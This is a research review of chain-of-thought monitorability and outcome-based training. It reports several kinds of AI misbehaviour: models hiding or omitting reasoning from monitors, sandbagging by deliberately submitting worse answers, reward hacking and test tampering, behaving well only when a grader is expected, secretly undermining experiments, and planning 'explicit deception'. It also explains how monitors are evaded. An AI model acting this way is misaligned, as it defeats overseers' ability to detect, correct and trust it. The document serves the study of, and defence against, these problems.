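OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, as Dhoot and colleagues found with easily decoded hints, and one that follows instructions about its trace may never disguise it unless told to. The study is therefore better evidence of how far traces could deteriorate than of how much misbehaviour monitors now miss.

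Keeping the grader away from the trace isn't enough, because a developer who does this could still make traces less useful for monitoring by improving the base model or changing its training data.

### Stronger pretraining

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For a text with tokens w₁ to wₙ, it is

exp( −(1/n) Σ log π(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) )

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. If it improves until every token has a probability of 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4.

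Written text often states a result without showing the working. To predict the number after an equals sign, a model may have to do the calculation internally. Getting better at such predictions could therefore make it better at answering difficult questions immediately. This would happen during pretraining, before the model had learned to write reasoning traces or received any reward for its answers.

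draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence of a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and the no-trace capability of the models later fine-tuned from them. The post calls on all frontier developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. A correlation can't show that lower perplexity alone causes the improvement, because stronger base models usually differ in size and training data too. But it would be surprising if a model learned to predict text much better without learning to do more work between tokens.

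This cause is hard to avoid because lower perplexity is a main goal of pretraining. A developer could choose a weaker base model and let it reason for longer, but the disadvantage of doing so, called the monitorability tax, would grow as competitors gained access to better base models.

### Recurrent depth

An ordinary Transformer passes each token through each of its layers once. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, passes each token through some of its layers several times before writing the next one. For example, a model with 60 layers might run the first 20 once, the middle 20 three times and the last 20 once. Each token would then receive 100 layers of processing from 60 layers of weights.

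Looping a model's layers weakens the argument from necessity, because the model can do more steps in sequence without writing anything. Let D be the number of layers each token passes through, counting repeats. A model can do roughly D steps in sequence before it writes a token, and up to about nD while it writes n tokens. Doubling D doubles the number of silent steps, but writing a 1,000-token trace still allows about 1,000 times as many steps as writing nothing. A model with a modest loop therefore still depends on its trace for long calculations. If a developer ran the loop hundreds of times per token, that dependence could largely disappear.

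Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, describes the reaction to news that Astra used recurrent depth in part of its architecture. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Others worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the method and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

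Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that monitoring could become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He also said that the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the loop in Astra is limited. A ninefold increase in the no-trace maths horizon would also be hard to attribute to extra depth alone, although the time a student needs for a problem isn't proportional to the number of layers a model needs.

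In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture did not cause the rise in trace controllability, but this does not rule out an effect on reasoning without a trace. Its November study found that some architectural changes do improve such reasoning, so recurrent depth may have contributed to Astra's no-trace capability even if it did not affect Astra's control over the trace.

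### Reinforcement learning

In March 2026, OpenAI reported more encouraging results on how well models can control their reasoning traces. Controllability scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 models. In two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control, but the effect tapered off with size. Controllability fell quickly with further post-training and longer reasoning.

A natural explanation for the fall is that outcome rewards favour whatever reasoning leads to a good answer, and obeying an unusual instruction about the trace usually doesn't help. Reinforcement learning also tends to lengthen traces, and long traces are harder to control. If this is right, ordinary training would make a model somewhat less likely to learn to disguise its reasoning.

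Astra showed the opposite pattern, with controllability rising markedly during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still investigating why when it released the model. The March scores are not directly comparable with Astra's 60.9%, which applies only to traces of a certain length. But the rise during training is still a real difference from earlier models, and shorter traces can't explain Astra's lead over Sol at equal lengths. The November study confirms that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, so the March result was not a general rule.

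Pachocki (2026) suggests in *An Alien Mind* that the training tasks may have contributed. Newer models work in more complex environments, where reasoning is increasingly mixed with using tools and communicating with people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which makes it less clear where supervision ends and the unsupervised trace begins. Pachocki also says that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.

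Suppose an agent reasons, sends a colleague a message, waits for a reply and reasons again. The grader scores the message for tone, length and what it reveals. If the model uses similar internal processes for the message and the surrounding reasoning, it may learn to control both. This would be feedback spillover through shared weights, with no reward on the trace itself. It could also explain why older models, trained mainly on separate problems with a single final answer, didn't show the same rise. OpenAI has not established that this happened to Astra.

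### Model-generated data and inherited habits

Developers often train new models partly on text that older models wrote. If this text includes reasoning traces, supervised fine-tuning makes the new model more likely to produce similar traces, regardless of why the older model wrote them that way. The new model can therefore inherit terse or uninformative traces, even if nobody penalised either model for candid reasoning.

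A trace that omits an important influence can still lead to the right answer, so checking final answers doesn't keep it out of the next model's training data. The tasks in that model's reinforcement learning may then push its traces slightly further toward such omissions.

Small effects could build up in this way. Suppose that 10% of a model's traces omit evidence that a monitor needs, and that reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of an omission by 1.5. The share rises to about 14%. If the next model started again from 10%, it would also end at 14%. But if each new model started from its predecessor's habits and its odds rose by the same factor, the share would reach 36% after the fourth model. OpenAI has not published figures like these for its own models, and a developer could interrupt the process by selecting more informative traces or generating fresh ones. However, selecting traces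 by content would not count as leaving them untouched in one of the stricter senses.

The November study links model-generated data to controllability, which is a slightly different concern. One possible explanation is that older models write this data in response to detailed instructions about style and content, and a new model trained on many such examples might learn to shape its reasoning to instructions as it can other text. The data may also include discussions of monitoring, which can make traces less informative, as Haskins and colleagues showed.

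Inheritance also makes it harder to judge a developer's current practices. A company might remove every known source of pressure on its traces and see no improvement in the next model, because that model learned from its predecessors' outputs. Redwood Research raised this possibility when it reviewed OpenAI's accidental grading.

### How much capability explains

OpenAI found that models' ability to control their traces and their ability to work without one had risen together. It attributes the decline in how much Astra's traces reveal mainly to greater capability. A stronger model can do more before it needs to write anything, and it may be better at managing what it writes.

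Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, argues that better models need shorter reasoning traces because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concluded that Sol was hiding its reasoning. Raschka sees no evidence that recurrent depth made Astra harder to monitor.

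Greater efficiency is a good explanation for Astra's shorter traces, but it doesn't explain everything OpenAI measured. On destructive actions and patients' opinions, Astra was still harder to monitor when its traces were as long as Sol's. Efficiency also doesn't obviously explain why a model would describe a hack as routine modularisation. These may be smaller effects with separate causes.

The size and timing of the changes are further reasons to doubt that greater capability caused them. The no-trace horizon rose much faster than its earlier trend, and controllability began to rise during a stage of training that had previously reduced it. Greater capability could still be responsible, for instance if models can control their reasoning only above a certain level of capability. But a change in the training data or tasks would also fit these observations, and Astra differed from Sol in too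 many ways for us to tell which explanation is right by comparing the two models.

OpenAI was fairly confident that there was no significant direct pressure on Astra's traces, but this doesn't rule out indirect pressure from rewards on the output. It had also discovered that it accidentally graded traces in some earlier models, though it found no clear loss of monitorability as a result. Outside researchers can't easily test any of these explanations without access to the model's training history.

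Greater capability would be the most worrying explanation for the decline, because developers have strong reasons to keep making models more capable. If a particular dataset or reward were the cause, they could change it in the next model. OpenAI says it is investigating whether it can reverse the rise in controllability. It also says it won't accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit, which it has not specified, unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.

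### Trends across developers

UK AISI tests models from several companies before their release, so its results depend less on one developer's methods. In May 2026, the institute warned that AI systems would probably become harder to oversee unless someone acted to prevent it. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported on the properties the institute had tracked since then, including what models can do without a reasoning trace and how well they can leave things out of one.

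The researchers tested the second ability by asking models to omit specified content from their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over traces of tens of thousands of words. OpenAI also found that control becomes harder as traces get longer. The models in the researchers' test were following explicit instructions, and the institute gives no figures for how often they omit such content in ordinary use.

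Recent models, including Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, have also become better at evading monitors in tests of this ability, but the monitors still caught nearly all the sandbox escapes that required the most complex actions.

UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Its results make it less likely that the problem is specific to OpenAI's training. But they can't separate the possible causes, because developers are improving their base models, extending reinforcement learning and using more model-generated data at the same time.

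Redwood Research has proposed that companies run experiments on how their training methods and architectures affect monitorability, and give outside experts the unredacted results. The experiments would include stress tests of whether a model can learn to reason without showing it in the trace. The experts would check the companies' claims, run further experiments and publish their findings, leaving out commercial secrets where necessary. With that access, they could compare versions of a model that differ in only one respect, such as the number of loops or the source of the training data.

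## Which alignment goals outcome-based training can and cannot reach

As reasoning traces reveal less, developers depend more on outcome rewards. These rewards work best against misconduct that a grader can see in the output, such as answering a dangerous request. They can't directly select for good motives, because two models that produce the same outputs during training get the same score even if their motives differ.

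### Two models that earn the same reward

For a training task x, let P(y | x) be the probability that a model produces output y, whatever it writes in its trace. The average reward is

J = Σ d(x) P(y | x) R(x, y)

where d(x) is the share of training attempts that use task x, and the sum runs over all tasks and outputs. Two models with the same P on every training task have the same J, even if their traces differ and they would behave differently elsewhere. A more careful grader doesn't help, because this is true of any reward R that depends only on the task and the output.

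Suppose an agent has to repair a company's database. A stored administrator password would make the job quicker, but the instructions forbid using it. The grader reads the log of the agent's actions and gives 1 point for a repair without the password and 0 for anything else. A consistent model never uses the password, while a conditional model uses it whenever it concludes that nobody is grading the job.

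If the conditional model recognises every training task as graded, both models score 1 on every attempt. In real work, the conditional model might correctly recognise 70% of jobs as ungraded and would then use the password in those jobs, while the consistent model would never use it.

The scores differ only if the conditional model sometimes mistakes training tasks for real work. Suppose it does so on 2% of them and so averages 0.98. At the step size used in the earlier spillover example, a network that starts out behaving in each way half the time would need about 5,400 updates to reach 99% consistent behaviour. But the conditional model can also raise its score by getting better at recognising training tasks. If its error rate falls to 0.1%, the same change in behaviour takes more than 100,000 updates.

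Developers can discourage a model from behaving well only during training by making training tasks harder to tell from real work. If the model could never tell them apart, it could not limit its good behaviour to training. Making the tasks realistic enough becomes harder as models learn more about how developers train and test them.

Sometimes the outputs differ but the grader gives them the same score. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes models that had to infer a rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". After reinforcement learning, they listed the correct label for each example instead of stating a rule, and a verifier that checked only the labels accepted these lists. A better verifier could reject them, but it could not distinguish between the consistent and conditional models in the database example.

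### What initial tendencies and training data decide

Rewarding two kinds of behaviour equally doesn't make them equally likely. If the network in the example had started out consistent in 95% of attempts, a reward that treats both kinds the same would create no pressure to change that rate. The final rate would then depend on earlier training and any effects of other tasks on the same weights.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the AI safety research group Geodesic, examines how a model's properties before reinforcement learning affect the result. One theme is "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which tendencies that start out strong gain the most. This gives developers a reason to shape a model's character before heavy reinforcement learning begins, as Anthropic does with documents about Claude's constitution.

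Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features of the training tasks strongly influenced how the agents generalised. An agent that does well on its training tasks may therefore pursue whatever was most noticeable in them, which may not be what the developer intended.

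Training on a varied set of tasks could favour a model that thinks about its grader, because working out what the grader rewards can help on all of the tasks, while a habit that suits one kind of task earns nothing on the others. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided that the tasks are diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the tasks must be, and the minimum diversity needed plotted against the starting rarity is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

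This is mathematically possible, but that doesn't mean it will happen. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would do about equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting, which asks the model to hack during training, may help because the model can then hack and earn full reward without a bad motive.

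The effect of an intervention on a model's motives is also hard to predict. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, discusses removing general knowledge about graders from training data. Current models tend to satisfy automated graders to the letter, and partly confine this habit to situations where they expect such a grader. A model that knew less about graders might keep the habit but apply it to people as well. Puria doesn't think this is the most likely outcome, and would probably support removing information about specific training environments and tests. But it is a possible drawback of Haskins and colleagues' suggestion to keep documents about oversight out of training.

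### Goals that a grader can check

| Goal | What a grader can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Whether the answer gives dangerous help | Why the model refused |
| Staying within authorised scope | Logged actions, compared with the permissions | Actions missing from the log |
| Not tampering with tests | Whether the work passes the original tests | Exploits that nobody has found |
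| Factual honesty | Statements with known answers | Whether the model believes what it says |
| No sandbagging | Performance below a known level | Ability the model has never shown |
| No scheming | Covert acts in staged situations | The goal behind them |
| Good conduct when unobserved | Conduct in tests that the model takes for real work | Conduct when the model knows nobody will check |
| Good motives | Nothing directly | Which motive produced the output |

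Refusal is well suited to outcome rewards because a grader can usually judge it from the request and the answer. Reinforcement learning with such a grader improved refusals in the deliberative alignment experiments.

To judge whether an agent stayed within its authorised scope, the grader also needs a complete log and a clear statement of what the agent may do. GPT-6 Astra's clean record in OpenAI's security exercises shows that staying within scope can improve greatly from one model to the next, but it does not show that an outcome reward caused the improvement.

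Test tampering is easy to penalise once the developer knows about an exploit, but models keep finding new ones. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) notes that the system cards of recent frontier models still report reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by the AI evaluator METR, in which Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model in METR's standard agent set-up.

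Graders can check factual honesty when they know the answer, for example when a model claims to have finished a job but the tool log shows that the job failed. They can't tell a lie from an honest mistake if both produce the same sentence. Rewarding accuracy may still teach a model to be truthful, although being accurate and being truthful are slightly different goals.

Training on conduct that graders can check may also improve conduct in other situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), OpenAI added a small amount of data to ordinary reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking, even when the added data came from a single domain. It was also harder to steer towards harmful behaviour.

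In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results in GPT-OSS-20B with 100 steps of training. They found much weaker effects in the two other models they tried. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

Broad improvement of this kind is good evidence that outcome rewards can shape general tendencies. The problem of equal outputs remains, because the evaluations have graders too, and a model that behaves well whenever it expects a grader would do well on dozens of evaluations. Bad behavior can spread similarly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that training open models to hack rewards produced some wider misalignment.

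### Sandbagging, scheming and unobserved conduct

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. In ordinary capability training, an outcome reward discourages it because better answers receive more reward. But in safety tests that measure whether a model can do something dangerous, a weak answer doesn't reveal whether the model is incapable or sandbagging. Deliberate underperformance has been documented at least once, though not in a test of dangerous abilities. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

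A grader can see some of a scheming model's covert acts, but not the goals behind them. Anthropic has published transcripts in which models secretly undermined AI research experiments that they objected to. One model let the altered experiment appear successful and disclosed the change only when someone asked directly. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its later behaviour. A model that reasons this way could behave well in training to avoid being changed, although the reasoning alone does not show that it does.

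Developers can only estimate how a model behaves when nobody is watching, since watching it changes the situation. They can stage tests that look like real work, but a model may recognise them as tests. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of behavioural alignment tests.

OpenAI and Apollo Research ran into this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, September 2025). They looked for covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information, and found them in several frontier models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They then used deliberative alignment to teach o3 and o4-mini a set of rules against scheming, and tested both models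 on 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Some of the remaining failures were serious. The trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test, and Schoen and colleagues showed that this belief itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the models recognising tests.

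For test recognition alone to explain the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, the trained o3 would have to suspect a test in about 97% of cases. This assumes that it never acts covertly when it suspects a test and otherwise does so as often as the original model. The figure would be higher if the original model had already behaved better when it suspected a test. If the trained model suspected a test in only half of all cases, its rate in the other half would be 0.8%, still far below 13%. Under these simple assumptions, recognition is more likely to explain part of the fall than all of it.

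Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that the researchers relied heavily on reasoning traces to find out why the models acted as they did.

Højmark and colleagues also point to the study's finding that the training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. One explanation is that such a model learns what that particular grader rewards, while its aims elsewhere stay the same.

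### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, published a way to distinguish between models that receive the same outcome rewards. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The definition covers models that seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model can also be reward-seeking in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

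If a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. The researchers tell them apart by changing what the model believes about the grader. They don't do this through the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve the prompt or take it for a test. When they tried using a prompt with GPT-5.5, the model decided that they were testing it and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

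Instead, they use contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority wants the opposite.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are the other way round.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

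The documents state what each authority wants but never describe an AI complying, so the model can't imitate an example. They include a second authority because a model that learns only that graders like a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake. Describing an open disagreement between the grader and the users rules out this innocent explanation for the model's use of the style.

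Let R(grader) be the rate of the behaviour when the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't, and R(other) the rate when the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

Δ = log( R(grader) / (1 − R(grader)) ) − log( R(other) / (1 − R(other)) )

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Log-odds make it possible to compare common behaviours with rare ones.

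To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the authority each copy was trained to please. The exception was the copy trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evaluations. The original model already leaned that way, and this copy had learned its role least well.

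### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for o3 with no safety training. They began with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and tested which of four authorities the model sided with when their preferences conflicted: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. Its choices between the other three changed much less, so it had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that contained an ethical dilemma.

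They then made the choice moral. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about whether the model should be honest or complete the task.

| o3 checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
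|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

When the late checkpoint believed that honesty would be rewarded, it broke fewer promises than the early one. A developer who tested it only under that belief would conclude that training had made the model more honest. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint writes in its reasoning that the leadership forbids lying and that the grader runs unit tests, describes its plan as "explicit deception" and carries it out. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

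Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to edit their tests. On short Python problems, the difference in behaviour favouring the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that hacked, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the hacks, so the models seem to have learned something broader than a particular hack.

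These results partly fill the gap left by outcome rewards, because they measure a motive without relying on the trace. Traces would have given incomplete evidence. On other tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so they took some of those actions without discussing the grader.

The evidence for a trend comes from one training run, and the checkpoints had not had the safety training that a released model receives. Fine-tuning could also change more than the intended belief, and the tasks were mostly short. The meaning of the behaviour is also disputed. A commenter under *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* doubts that o3 would tamper with the reward itself if it could, and thinks its goal in certain coding contexts is to solve the task. The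 promise experiment is some evidence against this view, since the late checkpoint mostly left the task unfinished when it believed that the grader preferred honesty. But a model that follows a grader's wishes would not necessarily try to seize control of the reward.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the study on checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the amount or kind of training, which would be good news for developers who can choose a safer kind. The documents might also have failed to change the model's beliefs in a way that affected its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own procedure many times before it worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model is ambiguous for this reason.

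Reinforcement learning did make Olmo more likely to mention that it might be in a test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in about three additional weeks of reinforcement learning, and the later version mentioned this roughly twice as often. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model can notice a test without caring what its grader wants. But a model has to notice graders before it can behave differently for them, and the additional training seems to have given Olmo that ability.

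### Putting numbers on training pressures

The equal-outputs argument identifies cases in which two models receive the same reward. It doesn't predict how common a trait will become in a real training run, where many pressures act together. In December 2026, Apollo Research and co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common (Apollo Research, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, 2026). They tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines, and they hope that measurements will give people a shared way to test the verbal arguments that now dominate the subject, including those about whether training favours reward-seeking.

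An example shows why the source of a pressure matters. Suppose a model discusses its grader in 20 of 100 attempts. Of those 20, 15 pass, as do 40 of the other 80. If the developer trains the model to imitate only the attempts that passed, the share of attempts that discuss the grader rises from 20% to 27%.

This could happen because discussing the grader helps the model exploit weak tests, in which case the developer should repair them. Alternatively, the model might discuss the grader mainly in long traces, which pass more often because they contain more careful work. Repairing the tests would then make little difference. Pass rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, but an experiment that varied only grader discussion or only trace length could.

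A framework of this kind can help a developer find and remove the cause of an unwanted trait. But an outcome reward will still score models with identical outputs the same, and developers can only track traits they can measure. To measure motives, they have to rely on reasoning traces, the model's internal activations or experiments like the one with contrasting beliefs.

### Whether supervising the reasoning would reach motives

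Some people conclude that developers should reward good reasoning as well as good outputs. A commenter under *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* suggests a reward for how well the whole trace fits the model's constitution. Another says a grader could judge an outcome together with the means used to reach it. Such a reward could favour a model that follows a rule because the rule matters over one that follows it because someone might check.

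When the reward also depends on the trace, two models are guaranteed the same score only if their traces match as well as their outputs. In the database example, the conditional model might write that the job looks like a test and that it should not use the password. A grader that read this could give the model a lower score even though its output was perfect.

This also would not necessarily lead to the obfuscation seen in OpenAI's experiment, because the rewards on the trace and the output need not conflict if the tests are sound.

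The objection is that the grader would still be judging a description of the motive. If the conditional model concludes, without writing it down, that it is in a test, its trace and output can both match the consistent model's. The argument from necessity is weak here, because a model may need almost no written reasoning to decide whether a task looks like a test. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that models do make such judgements without writing them down. A monitor of internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the trace mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unverbalised reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers steered the model away from its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell.

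Suppose a model behaves well in 100 attempts, 80 times for good reasons and 20 times only because it expects a grader, and its trace mentions the grader in 15 of those 20. A trace reward that gives those 15 attempts no credit might eliminate them and leave the other two groups in their original proportions, so that good reasons account for 94% of attempts. Or the model might learn only to stop mentioning the grader, and good reasons would still account for 80%. The traces would be equally free of any mention of the grader in both cases.

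The objection seems stronger for motives that take effect through a quick judgement, such as whether anyone is watching. Supervising the trace is more likely to work against a motive that depends on long planning, because the model would have to change or disguise reasoning it needs. In either case, the developer loses some of the evidence that Schoen and colleagues used to discover why their models behaved well.

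A developer could test the proposal without relying on the trace. They would train one copy of a model with a reward on its reasoning and another with outcome rewards alone, then, in separate runs, teach each copy opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the first copy adjusted its behavior to match those beliefs much less than the second did, supervising its reasoning would have changed more than the wording of the trace.

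## Training models to disclose more, in the trace or in a separate report

The penalty in OpenAI's experiment rewarded a model for revealing less. A developer could instead reward a model for revealing more, either in its trace or in a report written after it answers. Rewarding the trace breaks the rule that no reward should depend on it, so doing so is worthwhile only if it makes traces more useful to a monitor than leaving them alone would.

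### Why leaving the trace alone may not be enough

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers, where appropriate, to train the trace only to produce better outputs and actions. This removes one cause of obfuscation, but it does not reward the model for keeping its trace informative. If developers do nothing more, traces may not stay informative, and OpenAI already expects them to become less useful.

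Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, showed how traces can deteriorate without any pressure on them. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three kinds of task, each with a fault in its grader:

- In coding tasks, the grader ran only the two tests that the model could see, so the model could hard-code the answers.
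- In hard maths problems, the grader accepted any negative number.
- In the third kind, the model translated theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The grader checked only that the result compiled, so an empty statement passed.

On the maths and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the model was rewarded only for passing the grader. The traces looked like genuine reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, but the answers exploited the fault in the grader. This agrees with Yan and Hewitt's results on faulty rewards. The result doesn't show how often the problem would arise in ordinary training, because the researchers encouraged some of the hacks, for example by hinting at the negative answers in the prompt.

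### Rewarding a trace for predicting the output

Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding the mutual information between the trace and the output, which measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the task. Suppose a model writes one of two programs with equal probability. The mutual information is one bit if the trace always reveals which program is coming, and zero if both programs are always equally likely after reading the trace.

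The training algorithm estimates this quantity as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. For each output, the algorithm computes the probability that the model gives it after the trace that actually came before it.
3. It computes the probability of the same output after every trace in the group, and takes the average.
4. The reward is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the average, divided by the length of the output.

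For attempt i of n, with task x, trace z and output y, the reward is

r_i = (1 / |y_i|) × [ log π(y_i | x, z_i) − log( (1/n) Σ_k π(y_i | x, z_k) ) ]

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in the output.

In the earlier median problem, the model makes three honest attempts and one in which it empties `run_tests`. Suppose the code for the hack has a probability of 0.08 after a trace in which the model announces it and 0.001 after each honest trace. The average over the four traces is 0.02075, so the bracketed term is log(0.08 / 0.02075), or about 1.35. If the hack's trace were bland and made the hack no more probable than the other traces did, the term would be zero.

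The formula uses only the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to label the hacks, and there is no monitor that the model could learn to evade. In terms of Google DeepMind's framework, the two rewards need not conflict, because a trace can describe a hack and still score well on both.

The comparison within the group also creates a blind spot. If the model hacks the same way on every attempt, and would do so after any of the traces, disclosing the hack earns nothing.

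Anwar and colleagues tested the mutual-information reward under conditions that usually cause obfuscation, by also rewarding the models for convincing a monitor that they weren't hacking. Without the mutual-information reward, the models learned to fool the monitor on all three kinds of task. With it, the coding model unlearned its hacks, the maths model never started hacking, and the Lean model hacked less but didn't stop. On the coding and maths tasks, the monitor became about as accurate as it did when the researchers used the true labels to reward traces that led it to the right verdict.

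### A separate stage for repairing traces

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, a later paper by mostly the same team, uses the reward in a separate stage that follows ordinary training and doesn't reward solving tasks. The algorithm gives the same reward to the most informative quarter of traces in each group, so that training concentrates on improving the others.

The algorithm also limits how far the model can change which outputs follow a given trace. Otherwise the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code, such as writing "carefully" before every hack. The model could then predict its output from the trace, but the trace would not help a monitor. The algorithm uses the χ² divergence to measure how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's, and it penalizes the model more heavily when the divergence exceeds a set limit. This penalty applies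 only to the output tokens, while the mutual-information reward applies only to the trace tokens.

A model can respond to this training in two ways, and the reward doesn't favour either. It may keep misbehaving but disclose the misbehaviour, which the researchers call revelation, or it may switch to a different kind of trace that leads to different behaviour, which they call replacement.

The researchers first tried the method on models with damaged traces. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to hide coding hacks from a monitor. Another was gpt-oss-120b, which had learned to hide product defects after training on Haskins and colleagues' documents about monitoring.

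| Damaged model | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after | Share caught before | Share caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, hiding coding hacks | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, denying defects | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The coding model's undetected hacks fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%, and its share of correct programs rose from 11% to 49%, though the monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks. Most of this improvement came from the model switching to traces that already led to correct code. The other model's undetected denials fell from about 34% of cases with a defect to under 2%, though it still denied defects much more often than before the document training.

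In the coding experiment, the monitor caught more of the hacks without the limit on outputs, but its false alarms rose from 4% to 20%. Only 21% of the programs were correct.

A third model had learned to write very short traces, which lowered a judge's rating of how complete and readable they were. On hard science questions, the method recovered 56% of that drop while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the drop.

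Longer traces could have explained some of these gains, so the researchers trained other copies with a reward for length alone. These copies did about as well at restoring the shortened traces. But in the coding experiment, the monitor caught only 3.9% of their hacks, even though their traces were about as long as those from mutual-information training.

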